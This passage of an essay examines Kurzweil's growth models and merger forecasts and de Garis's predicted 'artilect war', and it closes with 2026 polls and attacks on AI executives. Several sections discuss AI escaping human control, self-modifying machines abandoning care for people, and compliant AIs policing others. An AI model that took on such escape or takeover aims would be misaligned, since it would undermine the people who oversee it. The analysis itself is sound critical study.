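The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil considered this conservative, since inventions often multiply one another's effects. The second makes the rate of discovery proportional to computing power, so computers twice as powerful produce new knowledge twice as fast. Together they give ordinary exponential growth. To get double exponential growth, in which the growth rate also rises exponentially, he added spending on computing, *N*, which grows exponentially at a rate *g*:

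*N = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>*

*dW/dt = bNV*

The solution, with *K* as another constant, is

*W = K exp[(abN<sub>0</sub>/g)e<sup>gt</sup>]*

The appendix considers two further possibilities as well. The table compares all four.

| Rate at which knowledge grows | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *abW* | Spending is constant, and discoveries never get harder | Exponential growth |
| *abN<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>W* | Spending grows exponentially, and doubling it doubles the rate of discovery | Double exponential growth |
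| *W + W* ln *W* | Pieces of knowledge add to one another's value, as users of a network do | Double exponential growth |
| *W<sup>p</sup>*, with *p* above 1 | More knowledge speeds up discovery more than proportionally | Infinite knowledge at a definite date |

Kurzweil rejected the last row because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His network equation is almost the same as the one Ord later used to show that growth can be faster than any exponential and still stay finite.

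The spending model, which makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, does not match the history Kurzweil used to support it. By his own account, the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate only tripled. If the equation were right, even a thousandfold rise in spending would have cut the doubling time from three years to about a day. The extra money must have bought far less progress per dollar than the model assumes, as Thorstad's evidence on Moore's law would suggest.

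Spending also cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Kurzweil expected the economy to accelerate too, with its underlying growth rate doubling about every decade. Starting from the 3.5 per cent a year that he gave as the American central bank's "speed limit" in 2001, growth would have reached 14 per cent by 2021, but actual American growth has been far lower.

For his dates, Kurzweil used a curve fitted directly to the machines instead of the model's constants. If *S* is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

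*S = 10<sup>6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11</sup>*

It reaches 10<sup>16</sup>, his 2005 estimate for one human brain, in about 2023, and 10<sup>26</sup>, his figure for ten billion brains, in about 2049. His brain estimate was a hundred times Moravec's, but the curve is so steep that the difference changes the date by only a few years.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil thought that progress in general was doubling in speed every decade. He wrote that the twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, his best-known figure, and that the first 100 of those years would take only 25 calendar years.

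The answer depends on how one treats the change in speed within each decade. At the start of the first decade, technology advances by one year of progress per year, and at the end by two. Applying the closing rate to the whole decade gives 20 years of progress. The next decade gives 40, and the one after that 80. Ten decades add up to 20,460. But progress reaches the closing rate only at the end of the decade, so this method counts too much. If the rate rises smoothly, the total over *T* years is

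*(10/ln 2) × (2<sup>T/10</sup> − 1)*

For a century, that is about 14,800 years.

| Method | Progress in a century | Calendar years for the first 100 years of progress | Calendar years for the first 20, then the next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rate for each decade | 10,230 years | 34 | 15, then 7.5 |
| Smooth growth | 14,800 years | 30 | 12.5, then 6.6 |
| Closing rate for each decade | 20,460 years | 25 | 10, then 5 |
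| Kurzweil's figures | 20,000 years | 25 | 14, then 7 |

The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, summarized one of Kurzweil's talks (Long Now, 2005) and gave 10,000 years of progress in the first 90 years and 20,000 in the first 100. Those figures also fit the closing-rate method, but the 14 and 7 years in the last column don't fit it, although they appear in the same paragraph of *The Six Epochs* as the 20,000.

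In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, Michael Bess used Kurzweil's figures of 14 and 7 years to argue that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd. If the time needed for twenty years of progress keeps halving, it soon falls to hours, and the whole series ends within 28 years. Kurzweil's wording suggests this halving, but a rate of progress that doubles every decade does not produce it. With such doubling, the first four steps take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the series never ends.

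The error in the century's total matters little to the forecast, because smooth growth reaches 20,000 years of progress less than five years later. It also doesn't affect Kurzweil's claim that the century would bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the last one, since ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024 under any of the three methods. The lack of a unit for progress is a more serious problem. Researchers can count calculations per dollar, but they cannot say whether antibiotics added more years of progress than the telephone.

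### A steep curve instead of a break

Vinge saw the Singularity as an event, the arrival of the first mind greater than human. Kurzweil defined it in *The Six Epochs* as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates would stay finite and progress continuous, and the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their minds.

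Kurzweil expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, and treated this as part of the same curve, which would otherwise flatten once technology outpaced human thought. But he fitted the curve to a century in which people did the designing, so it cannot show whether growth would stay on the same path, jump above it or fall below it once machines took over.

A smooth curve also gives no natural date for the Singularity. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where the growth becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee on an exponential curve depends on the scale of the graph. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 by combining the computing power that $1,000 would buy with the world's annual spending on computers. If $1,000 bought as much computing power as all human brains combined, a year's spending of $1 trillion would buy a billion times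 as much. Kurzweil considered that large enough to call a singularity, though his own formula does not reach it until 2049. A threshold of a million times would have given an earlier date.

Kurzweil also thought people could say something useful about life after superhuman machines arrived. He found it hard to see that far ahead when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but he later decided that human powers of abstraction were good enough. He expected people's understanding to grow along with the technology, so his disagreement with Vinge depends on the merger. People who did not or could not merge would find the changes as incomprehensible as anything Vinge described.

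### How the merger would work

Kurzweil placed the merger in a history of six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before. Physics and chemistry led to DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth epoch human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth the combined intelligence spreads through the universe.

The merger begins with copying the brain's design. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described how researchers could freeze a brain just before or after death and scan it in very thin slices. Better scanners would later image living brains from outside the skull. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he called nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection at close range.

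Kurzweil thought the brain's design would be simpler than its enormous number of connections suggests. A complete description of one adult brain might take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome contains only about a billion. After removing repetition, he estimated the brain's initial design at 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time, with experience adding the rest. The genome's small size is a fair reason to expect repeated patterns in the brain, but the genome works only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to interpret it. A short set of instructions can also produce something very hard to understand.

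Kurzweil had some working examples. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that imitated several stages of human hearing and could identify and locate sounds. Researchers in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to the neurons of spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same sort of pattern as a living one. Scientists at a Max Planck Institute had controlled the movements of a living leech with transistors that could detect or trigger the firing of a neighbouring neuron.

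Surgeons were already implanting devices to restore hearing and reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Nanobots could occupy billions of places, where an implant sits in only one or a few. Kurzweil imagined that people would swallow the nanobots or have them injected, and could order them all to leave. For virtual reality, the nanobots would block signals from the eyes, ears and skin and replace them with others. To expand intelligence, they would create new connections by radio, within the brain and between the brain and outside computers.

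These examples show that electronics can exchange signals with nerve cells, but not that a device can add intelligence. An implant that restores hearing supplies a signal the brain can already use, whereas a device that extended thought would have to exchange ideas with the brain, and nobody knew how neurons encode ideas.

Kurzweil insisted in *The Six Epochs* that the resulting civilisation would remain human, because the machines would derive from human design and because what makes people human is their drive to exceed their limits. He wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". By that definition, humanity would still be flourishing if all the people died out, because machines of human origin would remain. Moravec made the same claim more openly when he called the robots humanity's children. Whether merger differs from succession therefore depends on what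 happens to the people.

### The shrinking share

Kurzweil held that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part of a merged mind at least doubles in power every year. If a person starts with equal amounts of each, the biological share of the whole after *n* doublings is 1/(1 + 2<sup>n</sup>).

| Years after the parts are equal | Biological share if the machine part doubles yearly | Biological share if it doubles every 16 months |
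|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

The second column of shares uses the slower growth rate from Kurzweil's 2024 book. The slower rate delays the result by a few years but does not change it.

The biological part of a merged person could do a small share of the computing and still have much of the control. Hunger and fear depend on fairly small, ancient parts of the brain, yet they direct the rest of it for much of the day. The biological part could similarly set the goals while the machine part worked out how to achieve them.

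That arrangement would be hard to maintain. Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits were several million times faster than neurons. If a merged mind consulted its neurons before every decision, a machine without neurons could act millions of times in the meantime. If it consulted them only occasionally, the machine part would make nearly all the decisions and choose how to describe the options, so the biological part would be approving plans it could not check.

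In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for *The Futurist*, Kurzweil predicts that people will become more machine than human, and will achieve real longevity only when they leave their biological bodies entirely. The merger would then be a transitional stage, and people would keep their place by ceasing to be biological.

Outsiders might control the machine part of a merged person. In 2001 Kurzweil warned that governments, extremists or a clever individual could put nanobots in a water supply to monitor and even control people's thoughts, or could hack the nanobots already in their brains. A person who depended on outside software for 99.9 per cent of their thinking would have little power to refuse an update from its supplier.

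People who declined the merger would lose their economic role and political control, but Kurzweil denied that they would lose their lives. In a 2001 talk for Edge, an online science magazine, he said that the machines would seem to them like "transcendent servants" who met all their needs. Meeting those needs would take a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output, and biological people would not notice most of what else went on.

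*The Six Epochs* tests this promise in an imaginary conversation. Molly, who lives in 2004, worries that staying biological would waste matter and energy that could support a billion faster minds. Kurzweil answers that all life on Earth uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would leave nearly all of both for other uses. He compares this to people's efforts to save the rainforest, but Molly points out that the rainforest is not doing very well.

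She has the stronger argument. A powerful civilisation can be kind more easily when kindness takes few of its resources, but that does not give it a reason to be kind. People cut down forests they could easily keep, because someone wants the land. Molly's safety would depend on the machines' values, just as the safety of Moravec's pensioners did, and she would have no way to enforce the arrangement.

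### Whether the same person remains

Kurzweil argued that people who merge with machines can survive very large changes if the changes happen gradually. Like Moravec, he thought a person's identity lies in a pattern, and he compared himself to the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks. His version of the brain replacement takes many separate operations, and after each one he and his friends would agree that he was the same man.

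He then argued against himself. He would not give up his original brain just because a copy existed, yet gradual replacement ends with the same result, so it might also kill him without anyone noticing. He countered that bodies replace their own particles all the time, so by that reasoning everybody is constantly dying, and he left the question open.

The stream is a poor comparison for a merger that expands the mind a millionfold, because merging is meant to change the pattern that natural replacement preserves. Growing up is a better comparison, since a child becomes a very different adult and nearly everyone counts them as one person. But the adult's knowledge comes largely from that child's own life, while a merged mind would download skills that other minds had learned. Kurzweil also expected machines to pool their memories, combine into one and separate again. Even if the changes came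 slowly, it would become hard to say which parts of the mind belonged to the original person.

Gradual change also does not settle who is in control. A company can keep its name and legal identity while new owners gradually buy out the founders.

### If the machines come first

The merger can protect people only if the connections to the brain are ready in time. J. Storrs Hall (2006) thought Kurzweil's predictions generally very good, but argued in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* that engineers would build human-level AI well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. They could do so by combining existing software with a rough diagram of the brain's functions. Kurzweil had counted on machines to inherit human morals and values by copying the brain. Hall agreed that this would be the prudent course but thought a shortcut without that safeguard all too likely. Companies already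 used decision software that no manager understood, and they would adopt a better system if it increased profits.

*Reinventing humanity*, the Kurzweil article that Hall was answering, puts the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. If nanotechnology slipped by five years, human-level AI would arrive first. A copied brain might also be unsafe, since many humans have been tyrants.

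Kurzweil made detailed proposals for controlling nanobots. Designers could require every nanobot to get its instructions for reproduction from a secure central server, so that a stolen one could not multiply. They could also agree not to build machines that can reproduce in the wild. He preferred this kind of limited restraint to Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. Other nanobots would act as an immune system. He took encouragement from the history of computer viruses, because defences had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers.

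Kurzweil had no such proposals for runaway AI. In a talk published that year, he explained that every defence has to be more intelligent than the threat (Kurzweil, 2006). Nanotechnology could defend people against engineered viruses, and AI could defend them against nanotechnology, but nothing could defend them against a hostile AI more intelligent than they were. The best protection he could suggest was for society to practise openness, democracy and its other good values, so that the intelligence growing out of it would share them, though he admitted that this was not foolproof.

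In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, challenges the book's assurance that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us" by asking which of us it will be. He expects the wealthy and powerful to merge with machines first. He also expects that, without regulation, the gaps in intelligence between people will become larger than the gap between people and their pets, while everyone keeps their competitive instincts.

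Kurzweil could reply that technology quickly becomes cheap. His 2001 essay gives the example of speech-recognition software, which fell in price from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000 while improving greatly. Latecomers could buy the newest version without paying for the earlier ones. If everyone eventually bought similar equipment, the gap would not be permanent. But in the meantime, someone ten doublings ahead would have about a thousand times as much machine intelligence and could use it to stop the others from catching up. Vinge's reviewer had raised the same worry about a sinister elite.

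Hibbard also objected to Kurzweil's view that an open market was the best way to give AI human values, since nobody would want an open market in nuclear weapons. Kurzweil had just joined Joy in criticising the publication of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, so he accepted secrecy for some dangerous knowledge. The nuclear comparison is effective against a general preference for openness, but it is less useful as a guide to regulating AI, because companies sell AI to ordinary customers and a government could not lock it away like a stock of warheads.

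Hibbard's other criticism was more fundamental. Kurzweil had written that no purely technical strategy could work, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard answered that designers could build an intelligence that did not want to get around them. He also proposed using AIs that complied with regulation to detect and eliminate those that did not. His logic is sound, since an agent's intelligence does not determine what it wants. But his plan requires designers to know how to make a machine want the right things and to verify that they have succeeded. The compliant machines would also need to stay more powerful than the others, and Moravec's police clauses depended on the same condition.

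### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main dates. He expected AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation, by 2029, and the Singularity to come in about 2045. Other forecasts had moved closer to his. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus, which had hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s, reached 2029 in May 2022 and at one point fell to 2026. He joked that this put him in the slow camp.

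Kurzweil's account of the growth became more modest. In the 2024 book, he describes the improvement in computing per dollar as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic graph, which means ordinary exponential growth. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The curve in the 2005 appendix implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Growth was very fast, but the increase was only about a twentieth of what that curve implied, and doubling had slowed down when the theory required it to speed up.

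Kurzweil also changed the order of events. In 2006 he had put the nanotechnology breakthroughs before human-level AI. In his 2024 book, human-level AI comes first, and superhuman AI would then help people during the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to extra layers of artificial neurons in remote data centres. Kurzweil attributes the recent advances in AI to larger artificial neural networks, more data and cheaper computing, not to detailed brain scans. Both the sequence and the method are close to what Hall predicted.

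In this new order of events, the merger protects people less. For at least several years, people would live alongside machines at least as capable as themselves before merging with them, and would rely on those machines to design the devices that go into their heads. If the machines had bad values, the merger would give them access to people's brains. People would therefore have to solve the problem of control before the merger.

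Kurzweil still maintained that AI would extend people instead of competing with them. Yet he predicted that the machine part of a mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, which would leave biology with less than 0.1 per cent of the total. He also predicted that minds would expand by a factor of millions by 2045.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises Kurzweil for treating an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The criticism fits his earlier books better than the latest one, in which he says people must solve scientific, ethical, social and political problems along the way and that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, nevertheless found the latest book too idealistic about the ethical and social dilemmas. The book includes chapters on unemployment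 and danger. But if people must solve those problems before they can safely complete the merger, they cannot rely on the merger to solve them.

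## De Garis: a war over whether to build the machines

Kurzweil expected the merger to save people from competing with their machines. De Garis thought this naive. He expected that some people would merge and others would refuse, and that those who refused would fear their altered neighbours as much as the machines. He predicted that the quarrel would end in a war between humans over whether to build artilects, and that the war would kill billions of people before any artilect came to power.

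De Garis reached this forecast in stages. The 1989 *AI Magazine* article called for a world conference to debate artilects. The 1990 essay compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the atom might lead to. It also treated a worldwide ban and a peaceful way out of the conflict as serious possibilities.

The 2001 manuscript of *The Artilect War*, which became the 2005 book, is much gloomier. In it, de Garis predicted that the war would come late in the century and kill billions, which he called "gigadeath", and wrote that he had lain awake looking for a realistic way to avoid it. A short paper for a 2008 conference gave a fuller role to a third faction, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. De Garis was still making the forecast in 2012, when Danaylov (2012) reported in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that de Garis expected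 the issue to be mainstream by 2014.

De Garis called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, and admitted that he had chosen the names to favour the Cosmists. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he wrote that human extinction would matter less to him than artilects never being built. He kept building artificial brains because he thought that for another thirty years or so they would be useful without being dangerous.

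### Why artilects would not stay obedient

De Garis accepted that engineers could build machines that were fairly intelligent and completely obedient, but he worried about machines that could redesign themselves. In the 1990 essay, he argued that every mind has some top-level structures that it uses to judge everything else, and nothing higher with which to judge those structures. A machine that changes them has no standard for deciding whether the change is an improvement. Evolution solves this problem for living things because changes that help survival persist.

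De Garis suspected that artilects would have to experiment on themselves, making partly random changes and keeping the ones that worked. He called these experiments "Darwinian". The circuits that made artilects care about people could change too. Asimov's laws would not help, because they depend on a robot's basic design staying fixed.

The experiments would also use up resources. If the failed versions refused to die, each experiment would add another immortal being. Artilects could then limit their experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or go into space to find more material.

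The manuscript also argues that engineers would have to evolve artilects by varying circuits, testing them and keeping the best, because a brain has about a quadrillion connections, too many to design by hand. De Garis used this method himself, usually without trying to find out how his successful circuits worked. Engineers who evolve a machine know only how it behaved in tests, and testing a machine cleverer than they are could itself be dangerous.

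This second argument is stronger, because the first assumes that a machine would risk random changes to its own deepest aims. A machine that cared about people would expect such a change to make it care less, so it would have a good reason to experiment on its memory or speed instead. But that protects people only if the machine had the right aims from the start, and an engineer who judges circuits by their results cannot be sure of that.

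### Counting bit flips

De Garis measured the power of artilects in bit flips, the number of times a second that their parts could switch between 0 and 1. The 2008 paper gives these totals; the number of atoms in the last row is inferred from his total.

| Device | Parts | Switches per second for each part | Bit flips per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 |
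| Hand-held artilect | 10<sup>24</sup> atoms | 10<sup>15</sup> | About 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10<sup>37</sup> atoms | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>52</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |

The brain figure comes from 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. For the artilects, he assumed that each atom would store one bit and switch in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Multiplying the figures for the hand-held device gives 10<sup>39</sup>, which he rounded up.

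De Garis conceded that switching speed is not intelligence. He called speed and size prerequisites, and noted in 2008 that the best supercomputers already came close to the brain's 10<sup>16</sup> without being intelligent by human standards. Atoms flipping at random would score as high as atoms carrying out a useful computation. The parts also have to communicate, and light takes about a third of a billionth of a second to cross ten centimetres. In that time each atom in the hand-held device would switch roughly 300,000 times, so most flips would happen without any information from the other side of the machine.

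The Cosmists rely on these enormous numbers more than the Terrans, who do not need them because a machine only somewhat cleverer than people could be dangerous. De Garis wrote in the manuscript that one artilect was "worth" a trillion trillion people, which is exactly the ratio of the hand-held device's bit flips to a brain's. If bit flips measured worth, a supercomputer forecasting the weather in 2008 would have been worth nearly as much as a person.

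### Three factions

The Cosmists want to build artilects because they see humanity as a small stage in a long cosmic history. They treat the project as a religion compatible with science, whose purpose is to create gods. They also think that curiosity is part of human nature, so people will build artilects whatever anyone decides. De Garis illustrates their view with a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into a larger creature. The bacteria would not have minded, but Beethoven would never have existed. To a Cosmist, a ban on artilects would cause a similar loss. The comparison omits that bacteria had no plans or children to care about, and that they are still everywhere because larger creatures did not wipe them out.

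Terrans argue that nobody can predict how an artilect would treat people, so the only way to be sure of surviving is never to build one. De Garis also expected them to feel an instinctive horror of anything so alien. Their best argument is that a Cosmist who builds an artilect, even on another planet, risks the lives of billions of people who never consented.

Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and some hope that this will make the conflict unnecessary. De Garis replied that this could prevent conflict only if everyone changed at the same rate. He estimated that a piece of artificial material the size of a grain of sugar could do trillions of times as much computing as the brain around it. Terrans would think that a mother who added one to her baby's brain had killed the child and kept an "artilect in human disguise". They would become still more suspicious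 because nobody could recognise a Cyborg by sight.

### How the quarrel becomes a war

Taken together, the manuscript and the 2008 paper describe this escalation:

1. Household robots get cleverer with every model, until their owners notice that the gap between themselves and the machines is closing.
2. The argument spreads from researchers to the public, and political parties form around the three positions.
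3. Extremists sabotage laboratories, burn robot factories and assassinate the heads of AI companies. Leading researchers get bodyguards.
4. A machine causes a disaster. A household robot might poison its owners, or robot soldiers might get out of control.
5. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence. Countries that depend on the robot industry resist at first, but probably every government adopts the Terran policy in the end. Universities dismiss Cosmists, and the authorities spy on them at home.
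6. The Cosmists go underground, arm themselves and continue their work in secret.
7. The Terrans strike first to stop them, the Cosmists retaliate, and billions of people die.

The scenario ends differently in the two texts. In the manuscript, a few hundred Cosmists, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, settle on an asteroid. They develop a weapon, such as an artificial plague, and threaten to use it if Earth attacks. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have been expecting the attack and strike back at once.

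In both versions, humans start fighting because of what artilects might do later. Such a war requires machine intelligence to rise slowly. De Garis expected researchers to work out the brain piece by piece over many decades, which would leave time for political parties, incidents and bans. He admitted that he might be wrong, and that if machines suddenly took off, they could escape human control in seconds and make the whole debate irrelevant. If the sudden runaway Vinge described were fast enough, the Terrans would have no time to organise and de Garis's war would not happen.

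### The first strike as a preventive war

De Garis's Terrans would be fighting a preventive war, which a side starts because it expects its rival to become too strong to fight later. Once artilects exist, the Terrans cannot win, so they must attack while the Cosmists are still only human.

A simple calculation shows when this would save lives on average. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that artilects, once built, would kill everyone with probability *p*. If the Terrans do nothing, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion × *p*. If a war kills *D* people and is certain to stop the artilects, it saves lives on average when

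*p > D / 8 billion*

The risk of extinction has to be above 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,600, if the war kills 5 million people, and above 37.5 per cent if it kills 3 billion.

The strike might also fail, leaving the survivors to face the artilects anyway. If it succeeds with probability *q*, the condition becomes

*p > D / (8 billion × q + D × (1 − q))*

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Risk needed if 5 million die | Risk needed if 3 billion die |
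|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.06% | 37.5% |
| One in two | 0.12% | 55% |
| One in ten | 0.62% | 86% |

The Terrans in the 2008 paper plan on the small war. De Garis wrote that they would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, but he himself forecast that the war would kill billions. To justify that war, Terrans who believed his forecast would need to be far more certain that artilects were deadly. They could hardly claim to be, because one of their main arguments is that nobody can estimate the risk. They might still be confident that the risk is above one in 1,600, but not that it is above one in three.

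De Garis also expected the strike to fail in the long run. In the manuscript, he predicts that new Cosmists would appear after every defeat, perhaps over several wars, until they won. The Terrans would then be killing billions of people to delay the Cosmists' victory by a few decades. The delay would have some value, since people would live out their lives in the meantime, but much less than the permanent safety the Terrans were fighting for.

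The calculation leaves out future generations. Including them makes extinction much worse than 8 billion deaths, so a smaller risk of extinction would be enough to justify a strike. But a war on this scale might itself destroy civilisation or end the species. The calculation also compares war only with doing nothing. If inspections or a limited ban could remove most of the danger, war would have to be better than those measures too.

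### Why the two sides might not make a deal

Both sides would lose terribly in such a war, so both should prefer almost any compromise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found two main reasons why rational rivals might fight anyway. Each side has private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to lie about it. The sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement that both would prefer to war.

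Both reasons apply to de Garis's factions. The Cosmists would hide how far their work had progressed, and the Terrans could not rule out a small, hidden laboratory. That uncertainty would push the Terrans to strike early. They would be less uncertain if building an artilect required a huge, visible installation, as building the most capable AI systems does today.

Trust is the harder problem. The Terrans would have little reason to believe a Cosmist promise to stop at a safe level of intelligence, because nobody could punish the Cosmists if they broke it and succeeded. The Cosmists would have a similar worry, because if they gave up their weapons, nothing would prevent the Terrans from arresting or killing them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to advanced AI and concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of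 the commitment problem.

De Garis gave another reason, which was that the decision was binary: humanity either builds artilects or doesn't, so there was nothing to split. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but thought them less important because rivals can usually trade one issue for another or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems. In the artilect dispute, for example, if the two sides drew lots and the Cosmists won, the Terrans would probably attack rather than let the Cosmists build something that might kill them all. The choice is also less binary than de Garis thought, since people could agree on how capable the machines should be, how slowly to proceed and which tests to require.

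The 1990 essay proposed its own deal, in which spacecraft would take the Cosmists to a distant planet where they could build their artilects and live with the consequences. De Garis immediately saw that the artilects might come back, and that human defences would not stop them. Even if the Cosmists promised to stay away, they could not promise that machines they did not control would do the same. By 2001 he had turned this plan for peaceful exile into the secret armed asteroid.

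Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared this with Moravec's forecast. Both men expected the machine builders to go into space, but Moravec thought the machines there would leave Earth alone for some time, while de Garis thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists and try to destroy them. The forecasts differ because Moravec's retired humans let the Exes go, whereas de Garis's Terrans are too frightened to let the Cosmists leave.

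### The evidence for billions of deaths

De Garis based his predicted death toll on a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and then continues upward to billions in the late twenty-first century. Extending the growth rate between 1815 and 1945 to 2090 gives about 4 billion deaths if the Second World War killed 50 million people, and about 17 billion, or about twice the number of people alive today, if it killed 100 million.

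Three wars are too few to establish a trend. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed about as many people as the First World War by common estimates, and including it would make the rise look much less regular. The graph also stops at 1945, and no war since then has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. De Garis's total for political killing in the twentieth century also changed, from 200 million in the 2001 essay to 300 million in the 2008 paper.

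Even a reliable trend would show only how many people a great war might kill if one happened. De Garis compared the artilect dispute with the quarrel between capitalists and communists over who should own capital. That quarrel divided the world for decades, and both sides had weapons that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. His own example is therefore evidence that fear of destruction can keep the peace, though only moderate evidence, because neither superpower believed the other was about to build something that might kill everyone.

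De Garis's evidence that people would divide evenly came from his lectures, where he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. These people had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard a Cosmist describe them. Raising a hand also carried no risk, so the votes did not show what anyone would fight for. De Garis noticed that most people, like him, felt strongly drawn both ways. Elsewhere in the manuscript he predicted that fear would turn most people into Terrans when the danger became real, so he did not expect the even split to last.

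### Would the sides be evenly matched?

According to de Garis, he and Kurzweil discussed artilects in a BBC programme called *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil's account of the merger implies a reply to the war forecast, that no clear boundary would separate the factions. People would accept implants to treat deafness or Parkinson's disease, then better ones, and few would have to choose a side. De Garis answers that people would change at different rates. This answer has some merit, since a gradual change can still leave some people far behind others.

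The other reply is that the two sides would be badly mismatched. If Cyborgs thought thousands of times as fast as unaltered people and controlled the best technology, the Terrans would quickly lose any war. Earlier on, the Terrans would have the advantage. In the manuscript, they end up with every government on Earth while the Cosmists have a few hundred people on an asteroid, so stopping the Cosmists would be more like a police raid than a world war.

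A long war between equals could therefore happen only in a fairly narrow period, when the Cosmists had become strong but had not yet built an artilect. De Garis assumed that both sides would have equally advanced military technology, but did not explain how a hunted minority would get it. An unequal war could still kill billions. If a small group could make a self-spreading plague, it could do enormous damage before it lost.

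### How divided people are in 2026

Recent surveys show that Americans are more worried than de Garis's audiences were and less evenly split. In an October 2026 poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, although Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others.

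None of these questions matches the one de Garis asked. The closest is in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This majority shares the Terrans' opposition to building the machines, but opposing a company's project is much milder than wanting to kill its staff. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. None of de Garis's factions represents that view, and the people who hold it are the most likely to accept a compromise.

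The political parties have not divided as he predicted either. Ortutay and Sanders report that concern about the speed of AI development crosses party lines and that few Americans think either major party is better at handling AI. Even some leaders of AI companies, who would be Cosmists in his scheme, have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

People often oppose data centres for more ordinary reasons, such as concerns about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races as the November 2026 midterm elections approached. This opposition can slow AI companies, but it is poor evidence of a Terran movement. A company can settle a complaint about bills by paying for its own power supply, but that would not address a fear of extinction.

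The violence is closer to de Garis's third step. On 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". Local News Matters (2026) reports that the document allegedly called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. The man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that gunfire also struck Altman's home a few days after the firebomb.

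Other threats followed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of the two companies, and executives across the industry reconsidered their personal security, much as de Garis had predicted.

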